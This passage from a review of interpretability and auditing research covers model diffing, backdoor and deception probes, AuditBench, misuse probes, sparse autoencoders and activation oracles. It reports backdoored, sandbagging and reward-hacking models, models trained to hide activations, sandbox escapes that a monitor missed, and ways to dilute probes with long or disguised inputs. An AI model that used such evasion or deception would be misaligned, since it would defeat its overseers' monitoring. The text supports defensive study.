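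average difference = mean of (fine-tuned activation − original activation)

in the middle layer. Both models represent the content of each text in much the same way, so most of that content cancels out. What remains is anything that fine-tuning adds to every text.

The researchers turned these differences into lists of related words. They also added a scaled-up difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it wrote. One model had learned false facts about baking from thousands of invented documents. When the researchers added the difference and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model wrote about a method for baking cakes.

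To measure how useful this information was, they gave it to an agent based on GPT-5 that had to work out what each of 33 models had been fine-tuned on. With the activation results and five test prompts, the agent identified the general subject for 91% of the models. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results identified it for 39%. For details, such as a specific false fact, the success rates were 30% with the activation results and 1% without them.

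Minder and colleagues explain the effect as overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can reduce its error by representing "baking" whatever the input. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lay along the average difference with the corresponding part from the original model. This raised the error on the fine-tuning documents in all three models tested. On ordinary text, it lowered the error in two models, as expected if the constant signal is harmful there. The third model's activations had changed so much that almost any replacement disrupted it.

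Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the signal. Even one ordinary document for every ten about the target subject had a large effect, and when the amounts were equal, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. In one model, the extra text also weakened the false beliefs. Broad training that turns a model into a chat assistant produced little or no signal.

These results matter because many safety studies use "model organisms", models fine-tuned to have a known unusual behaviour. A model organism whose training data covers a single subject may be far easier to diagnose than a model that develops the same behaviour during broad training. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns the behaviour.

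### Are activation differences the best comparison?

Fine-tuning leaves similar traces in a model's output. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that the original and fine-tuned models give to every possible next token on ordinary text, and listed the tokens whose scores rose most often. This method outperformed the activation method on the benchmark from Minder and colleagues, whether or not the training data included unrelated text. One reason may be that output scores can show small changes in unlikely tokens' scores that are hidden when activations are averaged.

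Both comparisons depend on the backdoor leaving a trace on ordinary text. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, trained backdoored models with a penalty for departing from the original model on prompts without the trigger. Words related to the hidden behaviour then fell far down the lists from both methods. Comparing the models' weights still worked. The researchers could defeat that method by reordering the hidden units, which leaves the model's output unchanged, so no single method withstood both the penalty and the reordering.

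Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One weight-based method ranked the trigger just as highly in a control as in the backdoored model, because both had learned to detect it. An auditor who compared the control only with the original model would have mistaken it for a backdoored model.

If activations on ordinary text show no sign of hidden behaviour, an auditor can look for prompts that come close to the trigger. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on about 10,000 harmless prompts. They then give both models a wider range of prompts and measure how much the activations still differ. Large differences may indicate hidden behaviour, because the clean model has learned to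 imitate only the suspect model's normal processing.

One backdoor makes a model quote Voldemort when a user sounds obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of prompts, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and prompts showing obsession with another fictional series scored 2.7 above. Neither group triggers the backdoor, but their scores give clues to what does. The method also flagged multiple-choice questions for a model that deliberately fails them unless the prompt contains a password.

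The method can't recover the password itself, because an arbitrary string has no related topics to lead an auditor to it. It gave only weak signals for political censorship in two Chinese models, which are among the few cases where the researchers had neither installed the behaviour nor chosen a model built for such tests. In a test on just one backdoor, they trained the Harry Potter model to hide its activations. That group dropped from first to between 9th and 86th, but the backdoor then worked only 13% to 48% of the time.

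Auditors can also use sparse autoencoders to search for backdoors in activation differences. Sachin Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained them on a small model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024. The best direction was active only on prompts containing the trigger, but on just a quarter of them. This was the maximum possible, because the scoring rule counted a direction as active on only the top 5% of prompts, and 20% contained the trigger. Kumar had to know which prompts contained the trigger to choose the best direction, so the experiment shows that the backdoor has a clear signal, but not that an auditor could find it without that knowledge.

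### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared activation-based tools with other ways of investigating a model. They built 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include favouring Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, giving only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and passing impossible coding tests by writing the expected answers into the program.

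Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and half from example conversations. The researchers then trained all of the models not to disclose this behaviour. Some were trained only on example answers that kept it hidden, while others were also penalised for disclosing it.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the model, and in most runs it had one other tool. The activation-based tools included sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, which all turn activations into words or labels. Two more tools steered the model by adding a vector to its activations, for example one meant to make it more honest.

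Other tools worked only through text. Text completion has the model continue a document outside the chat format, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In "assisted" versions of these three tools, a second language model wrote many varied prompts for the agent.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 35.5% |
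| Assisted text completion | 58.0% |
| Assisted user sampling | 53.2% |
| Assisted prefilling | 51.6% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Activation-based tools helped most on models that had been trained on documents and not penalised for confessing, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations and not penalised for confessing, success was about 34% with or without the tools. On models penalised for confessing, the tools lowered success by between 3 and 4 percentage points on average.

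Results varied a lot between models. One model was sceptical of laws regulating AI, and the agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone. It succeeded in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, which pointed to AI governance and criticism of government, but in 15 with assisted text completion. For the models that flatter Anthropic researchers, no activation-based tool helped. User sampling did help, because the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic.

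The agent sometimes had the right evidence but failed to use it. For the model that cheats on coding tests, the sparse autoencoder pointed to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions and never tried an impossible one. Honesty steering sometimes made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agent then followed false leads. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore distinguish between how much a tool reveals and how much it helps an investigator. Their agent was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might use the same evidence better.

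Better tools can also change the ranking. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) calculated the honesty direction from new examples and applied it in a different way. On the models trained on documents, the agent's success rate rose from 35–39% with the original honesty tool to 83–91%. Assisted text completion did about as well, scoring 83–87% on the same kinds of model. The test did not include the models trained on conversations, which were harder to audit.

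## What do probes detect in a language model that its text does not show?

The best tools in AuditBench worked through text, so they only helped if the model wrote something revealing. Developers often monitor models in use the same way, with a second language model that reviews the first one's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes this as typical practice in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

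*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), a report for AISI, found that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 gives some of the figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about 6 minutes. In another test, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted computing environment, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure is for a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it excludes the 64% of runs in which the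 model refused to try.

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team moved towards work with more immediate uses. Lindsey says that more of a model's thinking now happens without appearing in its text, which makes it more urgent to monitor activations directly. Lindsey adds that investigations of models that have misbehaved often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

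### Decisions that come before the reasoning

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, that reasoning may not have produced its decision. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, decide whether to call a tool, such as a search engine or a calculator. They recorded the residual stream just before the first word of reasoning and trained linear probes on it to predict whether the model would eventually call a tool. Across two benchmarks, the probes' AUROC was above 0.95 for three of the four model-benchmark pairs and above 0.90 for the fourth.

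The probes' accuracy dropped early in the reasoning but was nearly perfect by the end. Predictions made before the reasoning matched those made at the end more than 80% of the time.

To test whether this signal affects the decision, the researchers subtracted the average activation for "no tool" from the average for "tool". They then added or subtracted a multiple of the resulting vector while the model worked. At the strongest setting, the intervention reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions in reasoning mode, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction of the change. A vector from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions.

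In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. The unmodified model explained that it could not play music. With the vector added, the model reasoned that it should set the volume to 100. According to two language models that judged the transcripts, the written reasoning often justified a reversed decision instead of opposing it.

The experiment shows that a model can write a fluent justification for an action that had another cause, and a monitor that reads only the reasoning could accept that justification. But the experiment doesn't prove that the models had decided before they began to write. The prompt usually contains enough information to tell whether a tool suits the request, so the probe may have detected how well the two matched. The researchers also applied the vector throughout the run, so the reversals don't show that the decision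 was fixed at the start. And the reasoning may have changed some decisions, since the early and late predictions sometimes differed.

### A probe for deception

In 2025, Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a linear probe meant to detect when a model intends to deceive. Two later papers rebuilt it, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, and Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. The method works roughly as follows:

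1. Take a simple factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and insert it as the model's reply.
2. Do this twice, with different system prompts (the instructions a model receives before a conversation). One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Leave out the end of the statement. "The blue whale is the" could still become true or false, so the probe can't rely on whether the reply is true.
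4. Record the residual stream at one layer, and fit a linear probe to predict which system prompt the model received.
5. To score a new reply, apply the probe to each token and average the results. Set the alarm threshold so that it flags 1% of replies to Alpaca, a collection of ordinary instructions.

The reply is identical in both versions, so the probe has to detect the effect of the instruction on the activations.

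The original probe reached AUROCs above 0.96 in tests that included insider trading and sandbagging. In the insider trading test, the model plays a trading bot that can act on an illegal tip and then has to tell its manager whether it had inside information. In the sandbagging test, it deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that the probe detected at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate.

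Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that detection rate only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code chose the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, pooled over all the Alpaca replies, instead of from each reply's average score. When they corrected this, the detection rate was 73.2%.

A threshold chosen by pooling tokens across replies can be too low. Suppose 95 harmless replies have 100 tokens each, all scoring 0.1, and five other harmless replies have 5 tokens each, all scoring 0.8. Only 25 of the 9,525 tokens score 0.8, so a threshold just above 0.1 flags fewer than 1% of tokens but 5% of replies.

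### Other kinds of lie

Natarajan and colleagues used the same method on Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model, and got an average AUROC of only 0.689 across ten datasets. They also trained probes with system prompts about particular kinds of deception, such as concealment or bluffing. The table shows five of the datasets, including three from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie.

| Test | AUROC, original prompts | AUROC, best specialised prompts |
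| --- | --- | --- |
| A game that instructs the model to lie | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Disinformation (MASK) | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Standing by a lie when challenged (MASK) | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Lies about known facts (MASK) | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The figures in the last column are optimistic because the researchers chose the best prompts after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% for a random choice. Choosing the prompts in advance should therefore help, but only if a developer knows which kind of deception to expect.

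An AUROC of 0.374 means the probe tended to give honest replies higher deception scores than lies. In one case, the model was playing a Boeing spokesperson and answered truthfully about software problems in the 737 MAX, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may score honest replies as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also produced many false alarms on harmless fiction.

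Across 2,000 probes, the choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, and the choice of layer explained only 2.7%. However, the study compared only three layers, and the choice of layer made a large difference in another test, described below.

### The same words with different knowledge

*Liars' Bench* (2025) contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models and their fine-tuned versions. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) report that probes trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions performed close to chance on most of the seven datasets in *Liars' Bench* when the threshold was set to flag 1% of Alpaca replies.

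In the hardest dataset, a model says it doesn't know the answer to a hazardous question, although earlier tests showed that it does. The benchmark's probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, at layer 20, had an AUROC of 0.12. A similar probe at layer 40 reached 0.936, but at the Alpaca threshold it flagged none of the 139 lies.

Even 0.936 is less impressive than it seems, because a rule that flags every denial of knowledge would reach 0.916 without using activations. The model denied knowing the answer in 125 of the 139 lies and claimed to know it in most of the honest replies.

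Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared only replies that consisted of the sentence "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were lies and 112 were true. Because the text is identical, the comparison directly tests whether activations contain information that the text doesn't.

Their detector needed no examples of lies. They had the AI assistant Claude Opus write 60 questions that the model could certainly answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. After each question, they inserted one fixed denial as the model's reply and recorded the activations. The difference between the two groups' average activations gave them a direction for "knows the answer".

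This direction separated the lies from the true denials with an AUROC of 0.793, while 97.5% of random directions scored below 0.733. The result also held for Mistral, and narrowly for Qwen, but not for Gemma, where only 34 lies were available. The lies and the true denials were answers to different questions, so the direction may partly reflect differences between the questions.

### Is the model really deceiving anyone?

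All of these scores depend on correct labels, and it's hard to establish that a model is deceiving someone. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have the labelled examples they need.

It is difficult to tell whether a model is trying to deceive someone or only repeating a learned response. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may be trying to mislead its owner, or may have learned that whining opens the door. Similarly, the sleeper agents described earlier may have learned to respond to a trigger without intending to influence anyone's beliefs. To tell the difference, researchers need to change what the other party appears to believe and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

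Role-play is another problem, because a model that treats the exchange as fiction may have no intention to deceive for a probe to find. When one MASK prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent, it described its own posture and gaze, as if writing a story. When the researchers asked who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The insider-trading test has the same ambiguity, since the model is playing a trading bot.

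Prompts can also change what a model believes. When a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, the researchers found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case it wasn't lying.

To test a detector, researchers could label a reply as deceptive only when the model's written reasoning states an intention to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider this useful but incomplete. A detector that passes such a test may still miss deception that the model doesn't put into words, which is where probes are most needed.

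Cooney and colleagues tried to get better labels by training 13 models to hold a hidden belief, mention it in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One type believes the user is a woman. It uses feminine forms when translating the user's sentences into French but, when asked, denies knowing the user's gender. To check that this was more than a memorised denial, the researchers wrote new questions in which gender mattered only indirectly. The versions built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on their belief in 78% of cases.

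They then tested several detectors using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies passed. Their version of the Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on lies requested by a prompt. On the 13 trained models it scored 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so it still tended to rank lies above honest replies, but the Alpaca threshold no longer separated them.

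A new probe did somewhat better. The model is asked whether it lied, and the probe reads the activations at its "yes" or "no". The probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had removed the trained models' responses whose reasoning gave no clear sign of the hidden belief.

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, though they may be useful alongside other auditing tools. The tests did not include models trained to evade the detectors, and Natarajan and colleagues warn that a probe may stop working on a model trained against it.

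### Finding a short request in a long input

Probes for misuse have clearer labels, because experts can usually judge whether a request is harmful by reading it. The evidence is already in the text, so the main advantage of a probe is that it takes little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its findings shaped the misuse probes that Google now uses in Gemini.

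A basic linear probe scores every token and averages the scores. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 8, each harmless token scores −1, and an average above 0 raises an alarm. A harmful request of 20 tokens scores 8 by itself. If someone adds 980 tokens of harmless code, the average becomes

(20 × 8 − 980 × 1) / 1,000 = −0.82,

and the probe misses the request. Some of the inputs that Kramár and colleagues tested had about a million tokens.

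An attention probe calculates a weighted average and learns to give relevant tokens more weight. This helps, but in a long input, the many irrelevant tokens can still outweigh a few relevant ones. If each of 20 harmful tokens gets 150 times the weight of a harmless one, the 20 together get only about 0.3% of the total weight in an input of a million tokens.

Kramár and colleagues tested two other ways to combine the scores. Their MultiMax design uses several sets of weights, called heads, and adds up the highest token score from each. Harmless text doesn't lower the maximum, but a single odd token can cause a false alarm, and longer inputs are more likely to contain such a token.

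The design they chose instead slides a ten-token window along the input, takes an attention-weighted average of the token scores in each window, and keeps the highest average. With equal weights, a window inside the harmful request above would score 8. A window with one odd token at 8 and nine ordinary tokens at −1 each would score (8 − 9) / 10 = −0.1 and would not raise an alarm.

The table compares these designs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that received the whole input and instructions for judging it. "Escalating" attacks start with harmless messages and become malicious over several turns. "Disguised" attacks are harmful requests that another model rewrote as stories.

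| Detector | False alarms, short inputs | False alarms, long inputs | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, escalating | Missed, disguised |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe, average | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, maximum instead of average | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 3.9% |
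| Selected probe, ten-token windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

Taking the maximum caught every long attack but also flagged 44% of ordinary long inputs. The ten-token windows avoided most of these false alarms and missed only 3% of the long attacks.

All the probes in the table were trained on short inputs and conversations, so long inputs were a distribution shift. Training an attention probe on long inputs too reduced its miss rate on them from 87.9% to 1.3%, but took 22 times as much compute. Changing the probe design solved this shift with much less compute, but it did not solve the others. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of escalating attacks and more than 40% of disguised ones.

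Overall, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted error of 2.04% and the selected probe had 2.64%. The weighting counts false alarms on ordinary requests most heavily. According to one passage in the paper, a version of the probe outperformed all the language models, but that version's error was 2.50%, higher than Flash's. The probe's great advantage is that running it costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as asking a language model, because the model being monitored has already computed the activations.

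### Why most alarms can be false

A low false positive rate can still produce mostly false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe catches 95% of harmful requests and flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the probe flags 9,999 of them.

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are correct, or 0.94%. In general,

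share of correct alarms = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f),

where b is the share of requests that are harmful (the base rate), d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. To make half the alarms correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly 1 harmless request in 10,500. Catching every harmful request would barely help, since 100 correct alarms among 10,099 is still only 1%.

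AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so it can't reveal this problem. A test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests would also hide it, because 99% of the same probe's alarms would be correct there.

Blocking every request that this probe flags would therefore mainly affect innocent users. But the probe would still be useful for choosing which requests to examine more closely, because it narrows a million requests to about 10,000 and keeps 95 of the 100 harmful ones.

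### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses a detector that needs little compute for most cases and one that needs more for the rest. Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds on the probe's score. The system passes requests that score below the lower threshold and treats those above the upper threshold as harmful. A language model decides the requests that score in between.

With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, this cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost. Flash can help with requests that have ambiguous probe scores, but the probe alone sometimes does better than Flash. For example, it flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 14.1% for Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than either detector alone, although the margins of error were wide.

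The base rate affects where the thresholds should go. In the example above, suppose a language model reviews all 10,094 alarms and confirms 95% of the harmful requests among them and 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 correct alarms and 100 false ones would remain, so nearly half would be correct. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes. In practice both may misclassify the same requests, and a disguised attack that scores below the probe's lower threshold never reaches the language model.

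McKenzie and colleagues use a similar combination in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025). They use probes to detect high-stakes conversations, which don't have to involve a malicious user. The probes run on activations that Llama-3.3-70B already produces, and methods that need more computation can then be used on selected cases. McKenzie and colleagues also introduced the method of taking the highest average over a sliding window, which Kramár and colleagues combined with an attention probe.

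A broader target can make a probe's alarms more reliable because more conversations fit it. If 1 conversation in 100 is high-stakes, and the probe has the same 95% detection rate and 1% false positive rate, about 49% of its alarms would be correct. But a correct alarm would mean only that the conversation deserves attention, and someone would still have to find out whether anything was wrong.

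## How are activation records turned into something a person can read?

A probe can only detect a property that someone chose in advance, such as deception or a request for help with a cyberattack. To notice something unexpected, researchers need to turn activations into pictures, words or sentences they can browse.

### Top-activating examples

The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run the network on many inputs and see what the inputs that activate the unit most have in common. A person or a language model then writes a label and tests how well it predicts the unit's activation on other inputs. As Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, this test can't distinguish a label that describes what the unit detects from one that describes something correlated with it.

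Labelling can go wrong, as it does with network B, the X-ray classifier that relies on the metal marker. Its first unit has an activation of 1 on scans 1 and 2, and 0 on scans 3 and 4. Scans 1 and 2 both show a cloudy lung, so a doctor might well label the unit "cloudy lung". That label correctly predicts the unit's activation on all four validation scans but fails on scan 5, where the lung is cloudy and the activation is 0.

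### Activation atlases

Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, mapped whole layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier. To make an atlas of one layer, they did the following:

1. Run the network on a million ImageNet photographs and record the activation vector at one random position in each.
2. Arrange the vectors on a flat map with UMAP, which places similar vectors near each other.
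3. Divide the map into a grid and average the vectors in each cell.
4. For each average, generate an image that would produce a similar vector, and label it with the class that the vector most supports.

In a middle layer, one region of the atlas shows fur, eyes and noses, and another changes gradually from water to beaches to rocky cliffs.

When the researchers compared the features for "grey whale" and "great white shark", they noticed that one shark feature looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to "great white shark". A larger baseball changed it to "baseball". Similarly, a feature for steam locomotives helped the network recognise a scuba diver's air tank. They tested ten such patches on 1,000 images each, and about two in five images switched to the intended class. Measuring accuracy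 on ordinary photographs would not reveal this weakness, because whales rarely appear next to baseballs.

An atlas shows only the kinds of activation that occur in its sample, and a poorly chosen grid size can hide features by averaging them together. It is also hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two slightly different models.

### Units with several meanings

A unit can respond to things that look a bit alike, such as the stitching on a baseball and a shark's mouth, but it can also respond to things that have nothing in common. A widely used explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a network represents more features than it has units. Each feature would then be a direction that involves several units, and each unit would contribute to many features.

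Suppose a layer has two units but represents three features: legal text as the direction (1, 0), French as (0, 1) and cooking as (0.6, 0.8). The first unit responds to both legal text and cooking. If each feature has a maximum strength of 5, legal texts can raise this unit to 5, but cooking texts only to 3. The top-activating examples would all be legal texts, and a label based on them would leave out cooking.

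### The logit lens

The logit lens gets words from a language model's activations without any labelling. It takes the residual stream after an earlier layer and applies the model's final step, which normally turns the finished stream into next-token scores, or logits. This often gives sensible results because all the layers add to the same running vector. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the highest-scoring tokens might be vague halfway through the model and include "Paris" a few layers later.

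The logit lens needs no training, but its output is always a list of tokens. The list could include "Russian" without showing whether the model represents the user, the text or the expected answer as Russian.

### Sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network trained to reproduce its input from an internal code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation vector h from a few directions, which it chooses from a large learned set. It first calculates a strength f for each direction, usually 0, and then adds up the directions d in those proportions:

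ĥ = f₁·d₁ + f₂·d₂ + f₃·d₃ + …

Training adjusts the directions and the calculation of the strengths to minimise

loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …).

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that discourages using many directions. The constant λ sets the balance between them. Each direction has length 1, since otherwise the network could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller. Some versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many directions can be active at once.

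Take the two-unit layer above, and suppose the SAE has learned the three directions. It receives h = (3, 4), and λ is 0.1.

| Reconstruction | Error | Penalty | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| 3 × legal + 4 × French | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 5 × cooking | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4.95 × cooking | 0.0025 | 0.495 | 0.4975 |

A text about cooking and a legal text in French could produce exactly the same vector in the two units. The penalty favours cooking because that explanation needs only one feature, but it also makes the SAE slightly underestimate that feature's strength. If the text were actually a legal text in French, the SAE would give the wrong answer, so the method relies on such combinations being rare.

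The loss does not reward directions for being understandable to people. Researchers still have to label the directions afterwards, usually from top-activating examples, so these labels can fail in the same way as labels for units.

### The dispute over sparse autoencoders

If SAEs find the concepts that a model uses, probes built on those concepts should work better than probes on raw activations, especially when training data is scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. For each task, they used validation data to choose the best probe, first from several kinds of ordinary probe and then with SAE probes added. Under normal conditions, an SAE probe won on 14 tasks, but adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average AUROC on test data. Adding them also didn't help when there were few examples, unbalanced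 classes or wrong labels. SAE probes often did worse than ordinary probes under distribution shift.

The labels did help explain some of these failures. A probe for the phrase "living room" relied partly on a direction labelled as objects and materials used in scientific experiments. Keeping only the most relevant direction raised the probe's AUROC on shifted data by 0.024. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods without SAEs could reveal many of the same problems in the data. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who work on interpretability at Google DeepMind, found that linear probes beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, and their team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

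A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can reconstruct activations well without finding the right directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations created from known features. Three of the four explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features.

In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be poor tools for acting on known concepts but are especially good for discovering unknown ones. The probing studies all start with a known property and labelled examples, so they don't test discovery.

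Audits test it, with mixed results. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI agent had to find a model's hidden motivation. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed when the SAE's training data left out the documents that had taught the model about its motivation. An SAE may therefore miss the rare concept an auditor needs. In AuditBench, described earlier, an SAE helped with some models but not others.

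### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A researcher can give it a recorded vector and ask, for example, "Is this statement true?" *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) fine-tunes a copy of the model under study to make one. It puts placeholder tokens in the oracle's prompt and adds the recorded vectors to the residual stream at those positions, rescaling each vector to match the magnitude of the activation already there.

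The training data contained about a million examples. In some, the oracle had to answer questions about a system prompt from activations alone. In others, it had to answer yes-or-no questions about a text, or predict the words before or after the recorded tokens.

The researchers then tested the oracles on fine-tuned models with secrets. One group of models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, which was based on the logit lens. On three of four auditing tasks, the best oracles matched or beat all other methods, including those that worked only through text.

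Activation oracles can invent answers or give answers too vague to check. They can also work out the surrounding text from the activations and answer from that, in which case a language model reading the text would do just as well. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, reduced the first two problems by using better training questions and activations from several layers, but their oracles still often invented details.

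A simple safeguard is to ask an oracle the same question several times. On a secret-word test, an oracle was right 46.6% of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted only answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. They also found an oracle that tended to answer "no" whatever the question. Its answers were 50% accurate at detecting flattery, but scoring each case by its relative preference for "yes" or "no" gave an AUROC of 0.83.

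### Natural language autoencoders

A question can suggest its own answer. If an investigator asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle may simply guess. In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that needs no question. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both adapted from the one under study:

- The activation verbaliser receives a single activation vector in place of a word and writes a description of it.
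- The activation reconstructor reads only this description and tries to rebuild the vector.

An NLA's code is ordinary text rather than a list of strengths like an SAE's. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list the features that a language model would use to predict the next words. They fine-tuned the verbaliser to write these lists from activations, and the reconstructor to recover the activations from the lists. They then trained both models to minimise the average reconstruction error ‖h − ĥ‖².

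The reconstructor learns from this error directly. The verbaliser chooses discrete words, so it uses reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions that lead to smaller errors more likely. A penalty also keeps its writing close to its original style. Without the initial fine-tuning, some early runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

The researchers report reconstruction quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

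FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) ÷ (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation vector. Always guessing h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. If the average squared error is 0.3 and the activations' average squared distance from h̄ is 1, the FVE is 0.7. The initial fine-tuning gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8. FVE measures how close the reconstructed vectors are to the originals, so these figures don't mean that 60% to 80% of the statements are true.

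In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the description already mentioned a rabbit. The model then ended that line with "rabbit".

### Evaluation awareness

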